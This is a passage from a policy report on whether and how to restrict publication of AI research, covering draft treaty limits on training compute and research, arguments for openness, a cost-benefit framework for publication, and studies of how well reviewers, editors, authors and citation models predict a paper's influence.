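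The most detailed version is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above $10^{22}$. The upper limit is low by current standards. Developers had already trained about 30 models with over ten times as much computation by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

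Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well, because better methods would make any limit on computation less effective. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run at the lower limit would match today's results at the upper limit, which is 100 times higher, after about 4.2 years (ln 100 / ln 3). Progress can also come suddenly. The Transformer arrived with little warning, and they cite an estimate that it alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. A different approach to AI might also need far less computation than deep learning does.

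Article VIII of the draft restricts "only research that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification". This includes:

- improvements in training general-purpose AI that "would significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", or that would "dramatically reduce" the computation required
- decentralised training methods "that would enable ASI development outside of monitored facilities", and methods designed to evade the limits on computation
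- advances in the manufacture of AI chips and their components
- designs for more powerful or more efficient AI chips

Governments would have to prevent prohibited research and could not fund, teach or publish it. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities".

### Drawing the boundary of a class

Applying this boundary still requires much of the foresight about individual papers that the restriction was supposed to make unnecessary. The last two items on the list are fairly easy to apply because they name a subject, but the first depends on what a training method "would" do. Google researchers presented the Transformer in a paper on machine translation, a particular application. An official applying Article VIII in 2017 would have had to see that the design was also a large step towards general-purpose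 AI.

Broader rules take less foresight to apply. Another version of *Article VIII*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covers any change to the methods for making frontier models "that would improve model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development". It also covers all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. An official could apply this version without judging how large an improvement would be, but it would also cover many harmless papers.

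Scher and colleagues propose that a committee with a representative from each member country decide which research to monitor and which to prohibit. The committee would revise the definitions as conditions change. This is better than fixing them in a treaty, since a committee can relax a rule that proves too strict. But it cannot recall a method after wrongly allowing its publication.

Some rules avoid forecasting by relying on what inspectors can observe. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which takes no position on what research to ban, suggests that inspectors check large training runs for new methods. An inspector can tell whether a method is new without knowing whether it is dangerous, but most of the methods flagged would be harmless because most new methods are. The paper also suggests limiting how much code a model may train on, perhaps to 5% of the data, to keep it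 from becoming good at AI research.

*The Closing Window* (2026) also leaves the exact scope of restrictions open, though it would ideally restrict only research that increases general capabilities. It says governments will probably need some restrictions on research if they want to restrain AI for more than a few months.

Labelling a company's computing time raises the same difficulty. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that might require a laboratory to spend at least 70% of its computation on customers and at least 25% on published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. Somebody would have to decide which experiments count as safety research. The rule would also push laboratories to publish safety work that Soares might want them to keep private.

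People dispute what even a ban on finished systems would cover. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes prison sentences of up to 20 years for violations. Its definition includes any system that has, or could easily be modified to have, abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would prohibit. If people cannot agree on whether an existing model fits a definition, they are unlikely to agree about a method that nobody has yet used at scale.

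Supporters of restriction can reply that a badly drawn boundary may still do a lot of good. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* speculatively estimates that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its former level. If progress fell in proportion to effort, then at 10% the limits on computation would take about 42 years to erode as much as they otherwise would in 4.2. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because a smaller field would duplicate less work. *The Closing Window* adds that restrictions on human researchers would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and defend it here only because they think the alternative could be human extinction.

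### Keeping research open

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), an early analysis, distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and does not recommend publishing everything. In the short term, Bostrom expects more openness to be mostly beneficial, because more people can use and improve existing work. In the long term, he still favours openness about safety techniques and developers' goals. But he warns that openness about code and science, and possibly capabilities, could leave competitors so close together that a developer who paused for safety would lose the race.

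Bostrom's division lets authors decide what to share by category, without predicting what each paper will lead to. It works less well when a safety technique also improves capabilities.

The critics of OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2 favoured publication more firmly. Shevlane and Dafoe describe several of them. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released a language model later that year, he accepted that there were dangers but argued that they justified openness, because researchers need access to a tool to guard against its misuse. Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code so that others could study the threat and build detectors. They argued that malicious actors could easily build their own version and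 that defenders need to know what an attack looks like.

Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two students who replicated GPT-2, compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the custom in computer security, where researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a software flaw. The critics who made these arguments did not need to know which models were dangerous, because openness is the right policy even for dangerous models if it helps defenders more than attackers.

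In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case against restriction. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to find uses for new methods and to adopt them safely. On this view, most of the risk depends on how people deploy AI, and society has time to respond. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands, because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. They also think it would make society more fragile, because if safety depends on a few companies keeping their models secure, a single leak can defeat it.

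Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email often has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a criminal, but email filters and browsers can block a phishing attack no matter who wrote it or with what tool. They also support incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and research on risks. These measures don't require anyone to know which paper made an attack possible.

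Resilience still requires some foresight about threats and enough time to prepare for them. Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may be far easier to use for attack than to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, as they think it may in cybersecurity, attackers could have capable AI before defenders have secured everything that matters. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that adoption is slow is also weakest for AI research, since AI companies are eager to use their own models and were already working to automate their researchers' jobs by mid-2026.

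Another option is to leave publication alone and control computing power. Such controls are hard to sustain because published methods keep reducing the computation that people need. Governments could try to slow the development of new methods by limiting the computation available for experiments. However, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that only very tight limits would slow it dramatically, and that governments would probably need to combine them with other measures, such as legal ones.

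### Who gains more from a publication

The 2019 critics assumed that publication favours defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe developed a framework for checking this assumption and thought the critics had borrowed too much from computer security.

How much attackers gain from published knowledge depends on whether they can use it and whether they would have discovered it themselves or got it from one another anyway. It also depends on whether knowledge meant for defence transfers to attack, as when attackers learn from a detector's design how to evade it.

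Defenders gain from a published paper only if they learn something new from it, either a useful idea or the existence of a threat, and can act on what they learn. Acting on it requires that a solution exists, that people work on it, and that defenders can put it in place widely enough to matter.

A simple formula captures most of this:

change in expected harm = L × [(1 − p)a − (1 − q)d]

Let *L* be the harm at stake, and let *p* and *q* be the chances that attackers and defenders would have the knowledge without publication. With the knowledge, attackers could cause a fraction *a* of the harm and defenders could prevent a fraction *d*. Publication then changes the expected harm by *L* × [(1 − *p*)*a* − (1 − *q*)*d*]. For a software flaw with the made-up values *p* = 0.6, *a* = 0.5, *q* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.9, the bracket equals 0.20 − 0.72 = −0.52, so publication reduces the expected harm by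 about half of *L*. For a method of imitating voices, *p* = 0.2, *a* = 0.5, *q* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.2 might be more realistic. The bracket then equals 0.40 − 0.08 = +0.32, so publication increases the expected harm by about a third of *L*.

Shevlane and Dafoe give reasons to expect AI research to resemble the second case more often than software flaws do. AI can imitate people, so its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive by phone. The fraud worked because people recognise one another by voice, and nobody can patch that useful habit the way they would patch software.

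Detectors offer limited protection. Grover's creators found that after their detector filtered out the articles it could recognise, the rest were harder to detect unless it could train on many new examples. Catching a fake voice on the telephone might require monitoring private calls, paying for a lot of computation and tolerating false alarms. Defenders such as Facebook also gain less from the publication of a result, because they employ many AI researchers and are among those most likely to discover it themselves.

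Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases in AI, and more often than in computer security. Their framework leaves out the ordinary benefits of science, which may outweigh the harm from misuse, so they don't conclude that researchers should withhold all those papers. Authors can also choose what to release. A scientific insight helps skilled groups that could almost have found it themselves, code helps less skilled groups, and trained weights help those who cannot afford to train a model.

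The framework mainly covers deliberate misuse, so it is of limited use in settling the dispute. MIRI worries most about AI that nobody can control. A training method that brings such AI closer could be dangerous without any attacker, and there may be no defence that publishing it would strengthen. Evidence that openness reduces fraud or hacking would therefore do little to change MIRI's position.

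As a partial answer to poor foresight, Shevlane and Dafoe also recommend that authors judge a paper by the family of models and methods likely to grow out of it. Some people thought GPT-2 was useless for disinformation because its text was hard to steer, but by early 2020 other researchers had begun to fix that. An author who considered the whole line of research would have been less reassured by the flaw.

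### What the disagreement turns on

Flagging risky papers works only if reviewers can identify the dangerous ones without too many false alarms. Those who would restrict broadly and those who would publish freely both think reviewers will miss too many. These positions would be harder to defend if authors or reviewers turned out to predict influence well. MIRI could then publish its harmless results, and advocates of openness would have less reason to oppose review, though they could still argue that withholding a dangerous paper hurts defenders more than attackers.

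Those who would restrict research most need to identify the dangerous classes accurately. They can accept restricting much harmless work, but most of the dangerous advances have to come from within the class they restrict. Chain-of-thought prompting suggests that this may not happen, since people involved with a game knew of it before most laboratories did. Supporters of flagging use a class only to decide where to look closely, so they can tolerate missing more of the dangerous advances. Advocates of openness do not need to classify research, but they need to know which kinds of attack to prepare for.

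The camps also disagree about what withholding achieves. MIRI and Conjecture think that delay is valuable because alignment researchers need the time, and that many short delays add up. Narayanan and Kapoor expect knowledge to spread regardless, and think secrecy concentrates power and weakens defences. Supporters of flagging would accept those harms to withhold a few unusually dangerous results. How long secrecy lasts is partly an empirical question, but the value of the time gained depends on how people use it. Someone who is certain that nobody can identify the dangerous papers should restrict broadly if a year's delay is very valuable and publish freely if it has little value, so poor foresight alone does not favour either policy.

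## How well authors, reviewers and editors predict a paper's influence

Conference reviewers, journal editors and authors all judge research before its influence is known, and their judgments can be checked against later citations. These checks test only one of the four forecasts behind a decision to publish, namely whether other people will build on the result. But researchers probably practise that forecast most, and several of the largest studies of it took place at AI conferences.

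### Two committees, the same papers

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, look back on an experiment they ran in 2014 as programme chairs of NeurIPS. They sent a random tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two independent committees. Both committees finished judging 166 of the papers and disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them (26%). Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would have disagreed on 37.5%.

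The disagreement looks worse among accepted papers alone. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists, so about half of the accepted papers would have been different with different reviewers.

Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the disagreement to individual opinion. They treated each score as the sum of three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers perceive + this reviewer's general leniency + this reviewer's own opinion of the paper

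After they removed leniency, the other two parts contributed almost equally to the variation in scores (variances of 1.28 and 1.27), so about half of the remaining variation came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, when NeurIPS received more than five times as many papers (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23%), and again about half of the accepted papers would have changed with a different committee. They agreed least on which papers were good enough for a talk or a spotlight. One set of committees picked 29 and the other picked 25, with only 3 in common.

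The 2021 data also include the closest thing to a direct test of flagging risky work. Reviewers could flag papers for ethics review. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, with only 3 in common. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 / 882), so the flags were not random, but when one committee flagged a paper, the other did so only about 13% of the time. The flags covered ethical concerns in general, not just dangerous capabilities, and Beygelzimer and colleagues note that reviewers were unsure what to flag, so clearer instructions might help. Even so, if NeurIPS had withheld every flagged paper, whether a paper was withheld would have depended mostly on which committee reviewed it.

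### Weak papers are easier to recognise than strong ones

Two committees can agree and both be wrong, so Cortes and Lawrence also looked up how many citations the 2014 papers had after seven years. A few papers receive enormous numbers of citations, so the two researchers used log₁₀(1 + citations), which counts a rise from 9 to 99 the same as a rise from 99 to 999. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between this measure and the average review score was 0.051, with a standard error of 0.049, which is indistinguishable from zero.

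They then searched for the 1,264 rejected papers and found 680. Among these, the correlation was 0.22, with a standard error of 0.038. This relationship is very unlikely to be chance, but it is weak, with scores accounting for about 5% of the variation (0.22²). Apparently, reviewers could separate poor papers from decent ones but couldn't tell which of the decent papers were important.

Part of the contrast comes from how conferences select papers. If a conference accepts only high-scoring papers, their scores lie close together, and small differences in score are mostly noise. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, illustrate this with a screening test for trainee pilots. Test scores had a correlation of 0.64 with completing the training among all applicants, but only 0.18 among the 13% with the best scores.

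A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters at NeurIPS. Suppose the correlation is *r* in one group, and that the scores in a second group are *k* times as spread out. If the underlying relationship is the same in both groups, then:

correlation in the second group = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

If scores follow a bell curve and the conference accepts the top quarter, the accepted papers' scores are about 0.67 times as spread out as those of the rejected papers. With that narrower spread, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would fall to about 0.15 among accepted papers. The actual correlation, 0.051, is about two standard errors lower. The narrower spread therefore explains less than half of the drop, and the rest is due either to chance or to a real difficulty in ranking good papers.

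A paper's influence may well be hard to predict. A careful reader can often find the flaws in a weak paper, such as an error in a proof or a missing comparison, but the influence of a sound paper also depends on things outside it, such as what other groups discover next. *Can scientific impact be judged prospectively?* (Lee, Vicente and colleagues, 2003) draws on the psychologist Dean Simonton's theory that scientists cannot foresee which combinations of ideas will prove fruitful. On this theory, a paper's success depends partly on later trends in technology and shifts in scientific values, which reviewers cannot foresee.

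In 2014, NeurIPS asked reviewers to record whether each paper could have a major impact or was unlikely to have much, in addition to scoring its quality. Among accepted papers, the correlation between these impact answers and later citations was 0.16, which is higher than the 0.051 for quality scores but accounts for less than 3% of the variation. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear papers make reviewers confident and also attract citations, in which case this predictor had little to do with judging where a line of research would lead.

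Prize committees have a hard task because they choose among papers that have already passed review. Lee and colleagues examined 1,682 articles from the journal *Human Factors*, which gives an annual award for its best paper. The 30 winners averaged 1.32 citations a year, against 0.59 for the other articles, and 23 of the 30 were in the more-cited half for their year. The award accounted for about 1% of the variation in citation rates, but a prize for one paper a year could never explain much of the variation among 1,682. A fairer measure is how many of the 20 most-cited articles had won, and only one had, a recall of 5%. One winner still had no citations after 27 years.

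### Influential papers that reviewers rejected

Some papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later received hundreds or thousands of citations. Cortes and Lawrence found that the most cited of them had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. They did not name it, and they blurred the points on their charts so that readers could not identify individual papers.

Famous rejections can make reviewers seem worse at predicting influence than they are. NeurIPS rejected three papers for each one it accepted, so there were three times as many rejected papers that could become influential. Accepted papers were still cited more on average, but acceptance itself brings readers, so it is hard to know how much of the difference reflects the reviewers' judgment.

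Even one such paper is a serious problem for anyone who wants to hold back dangerous work, because extra scrutiny for the papers that reviewers find most promising would have missed one of the most influential submissions of the year. Rejected papers also still reached readers. Of the 680 that Cortes and Lawrence traced, 427 had appeared at another conference or in a journal, and the rest were available online.

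### Editors and grant panels

Medical editors have more experience than most conference reviewers, and they often care about citations because these determine a journal's ranking. *Evaluation of Editors' Abilities to Estimate Citation Potential of Research Manuscripts* (Schroter, Weber and colleagues) tested ten editors at *The BMJ*, a leading medical journal. Between August 2015 and December 2016, the editors rated 530 manuscripts before discussing them, predicting whether each would receive no citations, fewer than 10, between 10 and 17, or more than 17 by the end of the calendar year after publication.

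Individual editors chose the right category for between 31% and 54% of the manuscripts. Whether that is good depends on how often a guesser would be right, which is what the statistic kappa corrects for:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures how much more accurate predictions are than chance, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. An editor who is right 45% of the time, where chance would give 35%, has a kappa of 0.10 / 0.65, or about 0.15. The ten editors' kappas ranged from 0.02 to 0.27, so the worst did hardly better than guessing and the best only modestly better. About 57% of the manuscripts received fewer than 10 citations, so an editor who always predicted "fewer than 10" might have been right more often than any of the ten, but would have had a kappa of 0 and found none of the highly cited papers.

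Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, argued in The Scholarly Kitchen (2022) that the verdict on the editors was too harsh. Davis pointed out that *The BMJ* rejects more than 80% of submissions without outside review, so the editors in the study were comparing papers that had already passed a strict screening. Davis also called the study's 50% standard arbitrary and noted that the journal's review process doesn't consider citation potential. These objections are reasonable, and the editors' decisions did have some predictive value. Accepted manuscripts received a median of 12 citations, compared with 5 for rejected ones, though publication in a famous journal probably accounts for some of the gap.

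Results from other journals are mixed. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* reports only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between referees' recommendations and citations at a German medical journal. It also cites research on the chemistry journal *Angewandte Chemie*, where papers the editors accepted did substantially better than those they rejected.

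Grant panels have a harder task because they judge research before it is done, as officials who wanted to slow a dangerous line of research would often have to. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) analysed 102,740 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all with scores in the best 20%. The scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in the citations that each grant's papers received. When a grant from the more-cited half was compared with one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score only 54% of the time. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

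Fang and colleagues took their data from an earlier study by Danielle Li and Leila Agha. That study covered more than 130,000 grants, including some with much worse scores than those in the later analysis, and found that better scores consistently went with more publications and citations. The two results are compatible because panels can separate strong proposals from poor ones but can barely predict which of the strong ones will do best.

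Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the NIH centre that runs most of these reviews, argue that no study of funded grants can establish how good the panels are. In 2007 and 2008 the NIH funded 17.4% of the applications they examined, and nearly all of the funded ones had scores in the best 30%. Officials also departed from the panels' ranking in about 15% of cases and negotiated changes to many projects, so the research carried out often differed somewhat from what the panel had scored. A proper test would fund proposals at random across the whole range of scores. The argument is sound, but it is not evidence that panels can predict which projects will succeed.

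### Authors' rankings of their own papers

Authors know things that reviewers do not, such as which results are fragile and what they plan to try next, but they also have an incentive to praise their own work. Asking them to rank their own papers against one another can reduce this bias, because they cannot put every paper first.

In early 2023, 1,342 researchers who had each submitted several papers to ICML, another large AI conference, ranked their own submissions by quality before the reviews came out. The rankings covered 2,592 papers. *Self-rankings as a predictor of scientific impact beyond peer review* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2026) then counted citations to these papers over the 16 months from July 2023, using the usable records for 797 of the authors and 1,527 of the papers.

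Authors' top-ranked papers received 20 citations on average, twice as many as their bottom-ranked papers. The ratio was about the same for papers ICML accepted as for those it rejected. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were the first choice of at least one author, while 14 had the best initial review score among some author's submissions. ICML had rejected 7 of the 22, including 4 that were the first choice of at least one author.

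This is the best evidence that somebody can recognise important AI papers in advance, but it is limited because so many papers were somebody's first choice. Ignoring ties, each author ranked one paper first, so up to 797 of the 1,527 papers (52%) could have been favourites. If the rankings had carried no information, about 11 of the 22 hits would still have been favourites. Chance would produce 17 or more only about once in 70 tries, so the authors probably did know something. But a favourite picked at random had only a little over a 2% chance of being one of these hits, compared with 1.4% for any paper picked at random. The figure for favourites would be somewhat higher if many co-authors chose the same papers.

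The typical favourite had only one or two more citations than the typical bottom-ranked paper. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that among accepted papers the median favourite had 8 citations and the median bottom-ranked paper had 6. Among rejected papers, the medians were 3 and 2. The doubling in average citations came mostly from a small number of very successful papers.

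In the 2026 version, 4.29% of top-ranked papers passed 100 citations (4.18% in the earlier version), compared with 1.43% of bottom-ranked ones. This threefold difference is substantial, but about 22 of every 23 top-ranked papers did not pass 100. The percentages match 12 and 4 papers out of 280, the number of authors with several accepted papers, so a few papers could change the ratio considerably.

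### From one author's favourite to the whole field

When authors rank only their own papers, the ranking does not compare their work with other researchers' work, so the top-ranked paper of someone who writes minor papers counts the same as that of someone who founds new fields. Authors with a single submission, about three quarters of the authors at ICML in 2023, have nothing to rank.

Su and colleagues tested how well the authors' rankings work across authors by using them to predict which papers would be in the most-cited quarter. Guessing would give a precision and a recall of 25%. The rankings had a precision of 31.8% and a recall of 30.7%, slightly better than the reviewers' final scores, which had 30.7% and 29.7%. Both missed about 70% of the most-cited papers. Among accepted papers alone, the rankings' precision and recall were both 26.1%, almost the same as guessing.

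When an outcome is rare, most of the papers flagged for it will be false alarms. The imaginary conference from the start of the report has 10,000 papers, 20 of which will contribute to a dangerous capability. If authors' favourites made up 52% of the papers and included 77% of the important ones, as at ICML, somebody would have to examine 5,200 papers to catch about 15 of the 20, a precision of 0.3%. Even this assumes that authors recognise dangerous papers as easily as they recognise papers that others will cite.

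It is also unclear how much of the authors' success was foresight. Researchers may promote their favourites more and do more follow-up work on them, which would make the forecast partly self-fulfilling. Su and colleagues found that the difference persisted without self-citations and that favourites had not gone online noticeably earlier. They also found a gap already in the first two months after the conference opened, which they consider too soon for publicity there to have produced new papers. But more than half of the submissions were online before the authors saw their reviews, so authors could have begun promoting them months earlier.

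### How authors overrate their prospects

Authors do much worse when judging a paper's chances outright. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2024), in *How do authors' perceptions of their papers compare with co-authors' perceptions*, asked people submitting to NeurIPS in 2021 how likely the conference was to accept each of their papers. The question included the conference's acceptance rate in recent years, about 21%. The median answer was 70%, but the conference accepted 25.8% of papers.

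The Brier score, one measure of such forecasts, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as 0. Lower scores are better. Predicting 25% for every paper would have scored about 0.19, and predicting 50% would have scored 0.25. Male authors scored 0.40 and female authors 0.44. Even authors whom NeurIPS had invited to oversee other reviewers scored 0.33, so they would have done better by predicting the usual acceptance rate for every paper.

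When authors gave their paper a 35% or lower chance of acceptance, their predictions were close to the actual acceptance rate. Above 35%, their predictions were unrelated to it, so a paper whose author was 90% sure was no more likely to be accepted than one whose author was 50% sure. Like reviewers, authors seem able to recognise their weak papers but not to tell which of the others will succeed.

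These figures need some caution because Rastogi and colleagues received answers for only about 27% of the possible combinations of author and paper, and some authors may have exaggerated in case a reviewer saw their answers. Acceptance is also partly random, as the two-committee experiments show, so nobody could have predicted it well. But that randomness was a reason to give moderate probabilities, and authors gave confident ones instead.

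Authors also disagree with one another. When two co-authors ranked the same pair of joint papers, they put them in opposite orders 32% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Whether a paper is judged important may therefore depend on which author is asked.

Authors are less overconfident when they compare their own papers than when they predict whether one will succeed. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asked authors how likely it was that reviewers would score their bottom-ranked paper at least as highly as their top-ranked one. The average estimate was 36.6%, and reviewers did so in 42.2% of cases, so authors were only slightly overconfident in their rankings.

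Authors remain partial to their own papers even in hindsight. Radicchi, Weissman and Bollen (2016), in *Quantifying perceived impact of scientific publications*, showed researchers pairs of existing papers and asked which had been more influential for their own research. When one paper was their own and the other was among the most-cited papers in their reference lists, they chose their own 61% of the time, although it had more citations in only 0.5% of the pairs. Researchers do build on their previous work, so this preference is not entirely vanity.

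When both papers were their own, the researchers picked the more-cited one 61% of the time, and almost 75% of the time when the difference was at least 50 citations. They made these choices with years of hindsight, after the citations had accumulated, so one should not expect an author who has just finished writing to do much better. A low match does not prove poor judgement, though, since a paper can shape one researcher's work without attracting many citations. When Radicchi and colleagues offered two highly cited papers by other people, respondents chose the more-cited one 51% of the time.

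### Using what authors know

In 2026, ICML began using authors' rankings of their own papers to find low-quality reviews, a purpose that tolerates many false alarms (Su and Su, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*). A program calculates the scores closest to the reviewers' own that match the author's ranking. For example, if four papers receive 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author thinks the third is better than the second, the adjusted scores are 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3. If the adjusted and original scores differ greatly, the people in charge of the paper can recheck the reviews or ask for another. The program flagged about 1,000 submissions, roughly one for each area chair (the person who oversees the reviewing of a group of papers).

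A safety check could similarly ask authors to name the paper they expect to matter most, and somebody could then take a second look at it. Using the same answers to decide whether to withhold papers would be harder. In 2023 the authors knew that their rankings would not affect any decision, and only 59.4% said they would be likely to give the same ranking if a decision depended on it. An author who expected the top-ranked paper to be delayed would have a good reason to rank it lower.

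## How well citation data and AI models predict influence

Authors and reviewers judge a new paper by reading it. A statistical model can instead extrapolate from the citations the paper already has, and a language model can learn from hundreds of thousands of earlier papers which kinds of abstract tend to precede success.

Some of this evidence, such as early citations, comes too late to help an author decide whether to publish. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes forecasts made in advance from "peeking", which means extrapolating from how something does at first. A film's opening weekend, for example, is a good guide to its total takings, but it can't help anyone decide whether to make the film.

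### A formula for citations over time

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, built a forecasting formula from three observations. Researchers are more likely to notice and cite a paper that already has many citations. They lose interest in it as its ideas become familiar. And some papers appeal to them more than others do. Together, these give the number of citations a paper has at time *t* after publication:

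$$c(t) = m\left(e^{\lambda\,\Phi\left(\frac{\ln t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)}-1\right)$$

Here *m* is the average number of references in a new paper, which Wang and colleagues set at 30, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The other three numbers differ from paper to paper:

- Fitness (λ) is how strongly the paper attracts citations compared with other papers. It sums up how researchers respond to the paper and makes no attempt to measure its real worth.
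- Immediacy (μ) determines when the citations arrive. The paper takes a time of roughly $e^{\mu}$ to collect the bulk of them.
- Longevity (σ) determines how slowly interest fades.

As time passes, Φ approaches 1, so a paper's final citation total is $m(e^{\lambda}-1)$ and depends only on its fitness. Papers with a fitness of 1, 2, and 3 end up with about 52, 192, and 573 citations, respectively. The totals rise this steeply because each citation makes the next one more likely.

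Wang and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the first five years of citations for 1960s papers from the *Physical Review* journals. They then forecast a range for each paper's citation total 30 years after publication, and 93.5% of the totals fell within their ranges. Three older growth formulas did much worse, each underestimating more than half of the papers by over two standard deviations. The test was a success, but a forecast range can be correct and still be too wide to guide a decision.

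In 2014 Jian Wang, Yajun Mei and Diana Hicks repeated the analysis and reported that the formula predicted long-term citations less accurately than a simple count of early citations. For some papers, it produced absurdly high values and enormous errors. Estimating the formula's three numbers from a few years of sparse citations can easily cause this. If the estimate for one of them, fitness, is 10, the formula predicts about 660,000 citations. Barabási's team answered that the errors came from overfitting (matching the noise in a small amount of data), which standard statistical methods prevent. They said the formula beat the simple count once they made that correction. Even if they were right, the formula needs several years of citations before it can make a prediction.

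Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula cannot anticipate outside events, such as the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in the 1980s, which revived interest in older papers on superconductivity. They also note that early and long-term citation counts are correlated for most papers, but not for those that end up with the most citations. A forecaster of capability gains would most want to find those highly cited papers.

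### Early citations against expert reviewers

Simple early citation counts still predict influence better than experts do. In *Peer review vs bibliometrics*, Abramo, D'Angelo and Reale (2019) examined 7,276 publications from Italy's first national research assessment, which covered 2001 to 2003. At least two experts had reviewed each publication and placed it in one of four classes, the highest for work in the top 20% by international standards. Abramo and colleagues sorted the same publications into the same four classes by their citations up to January 2018, and tested how well the experts' ratings predicted the result. They also tested a score that combined early citations with the journal's impact factor, the average number of citations its recent papers receive.

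They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. As before, 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their counts also give each method's precision and recall for the top class, which ended up with 46% of the publications.

| Method | Weighted kappa | Precision for the top class | Recall for the top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reviewers | 0.17 | 62% | 45% |
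| Early score after one year | 0.35 | 67% | 70% |
| Early score after three years | 0.55 | 76% | 80% |

The three-year score did better than the reviewers in all eight fields. In mathematics and computer science, its kappa was 0.48, compared with 0.14 for the reviewers.

The comparison is a little unfair to the reviewers. They were rating quality and were not asked to forecast citations, while Abramo and colleagues weighted the early score to best predict later citations. But the reviewers had an advantage over anyone who screens manuscripts, because the work they judged was already published.

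A lack of citations after one year is weak evidence about a paper's later impact, but after three years it is much stronger evidence. Of the 1,004 publications with the lowest early score after one year, 182 (18%) finished in the top class. After three years, only 36 of 728 (5%) did. An older study, quoted in *Predicting the long-term citation impact of recent publications* (Stegehuis, Litvak and Waltman, 2015), found a similar pattern over a longer period. For publications from 1980 in the Web of Science, a large citation database, the rank correlation between early citations and the total after 31 years was 0.27 in the first year and 0.76 in the third.

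Stegehuis and colleagues think it is a mistake to predict a single citation count, because so much is uncertain early on. Their model uses first-year citations and the journal's impact factor to estimate how likely a paper is to reach each level of citations. Forecasts of danger would also be more useful if they gave the probability of each outcome, since a 1% chance of enormous influence can matter more than the most likely outcome.

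By the third year, everyone who wanted to read the paper has read it. A forecast made then is too late to inform the decision to publish, but it could still help people decide which defences to fund, or whether to release code that the authors had kept back.

### Papers that become influential late

Some papers have almost no early citations to extrapolate from. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that hardly anyone cites for years and that many people then suddenly begin to cite. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, introduced a measure of this, the beauty coefficient. They draw a straight line from the citations a paper received in its year of publication to the citations it received in its busiest year. For each year up to the busiest, they take the gap between the line and the actual citations, and divide it by the actual citations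 (or by 1 if there were none). The coefficient is the sum:

$$B=\sum_{t=0}^{t_m}\frac{\ell_t-c_t}{\max(1,c_t)}$$

Here $c_t$ is the number of citations in year *t*, $\ell_t$ is the height of the line in that year, and $t_m$ is the year with the most citations. Suppose nobody cites a paper until year 10, when it receives 20 citations, its yearly peak. The line rises by 2 each year, so *B* is 0 + 2 + 4 + ... + 18 = 90. If the same peak had come in year 20, *B* would be 190. A paper whose citations rise by the same amount each year until their peak has a *B* of 0.

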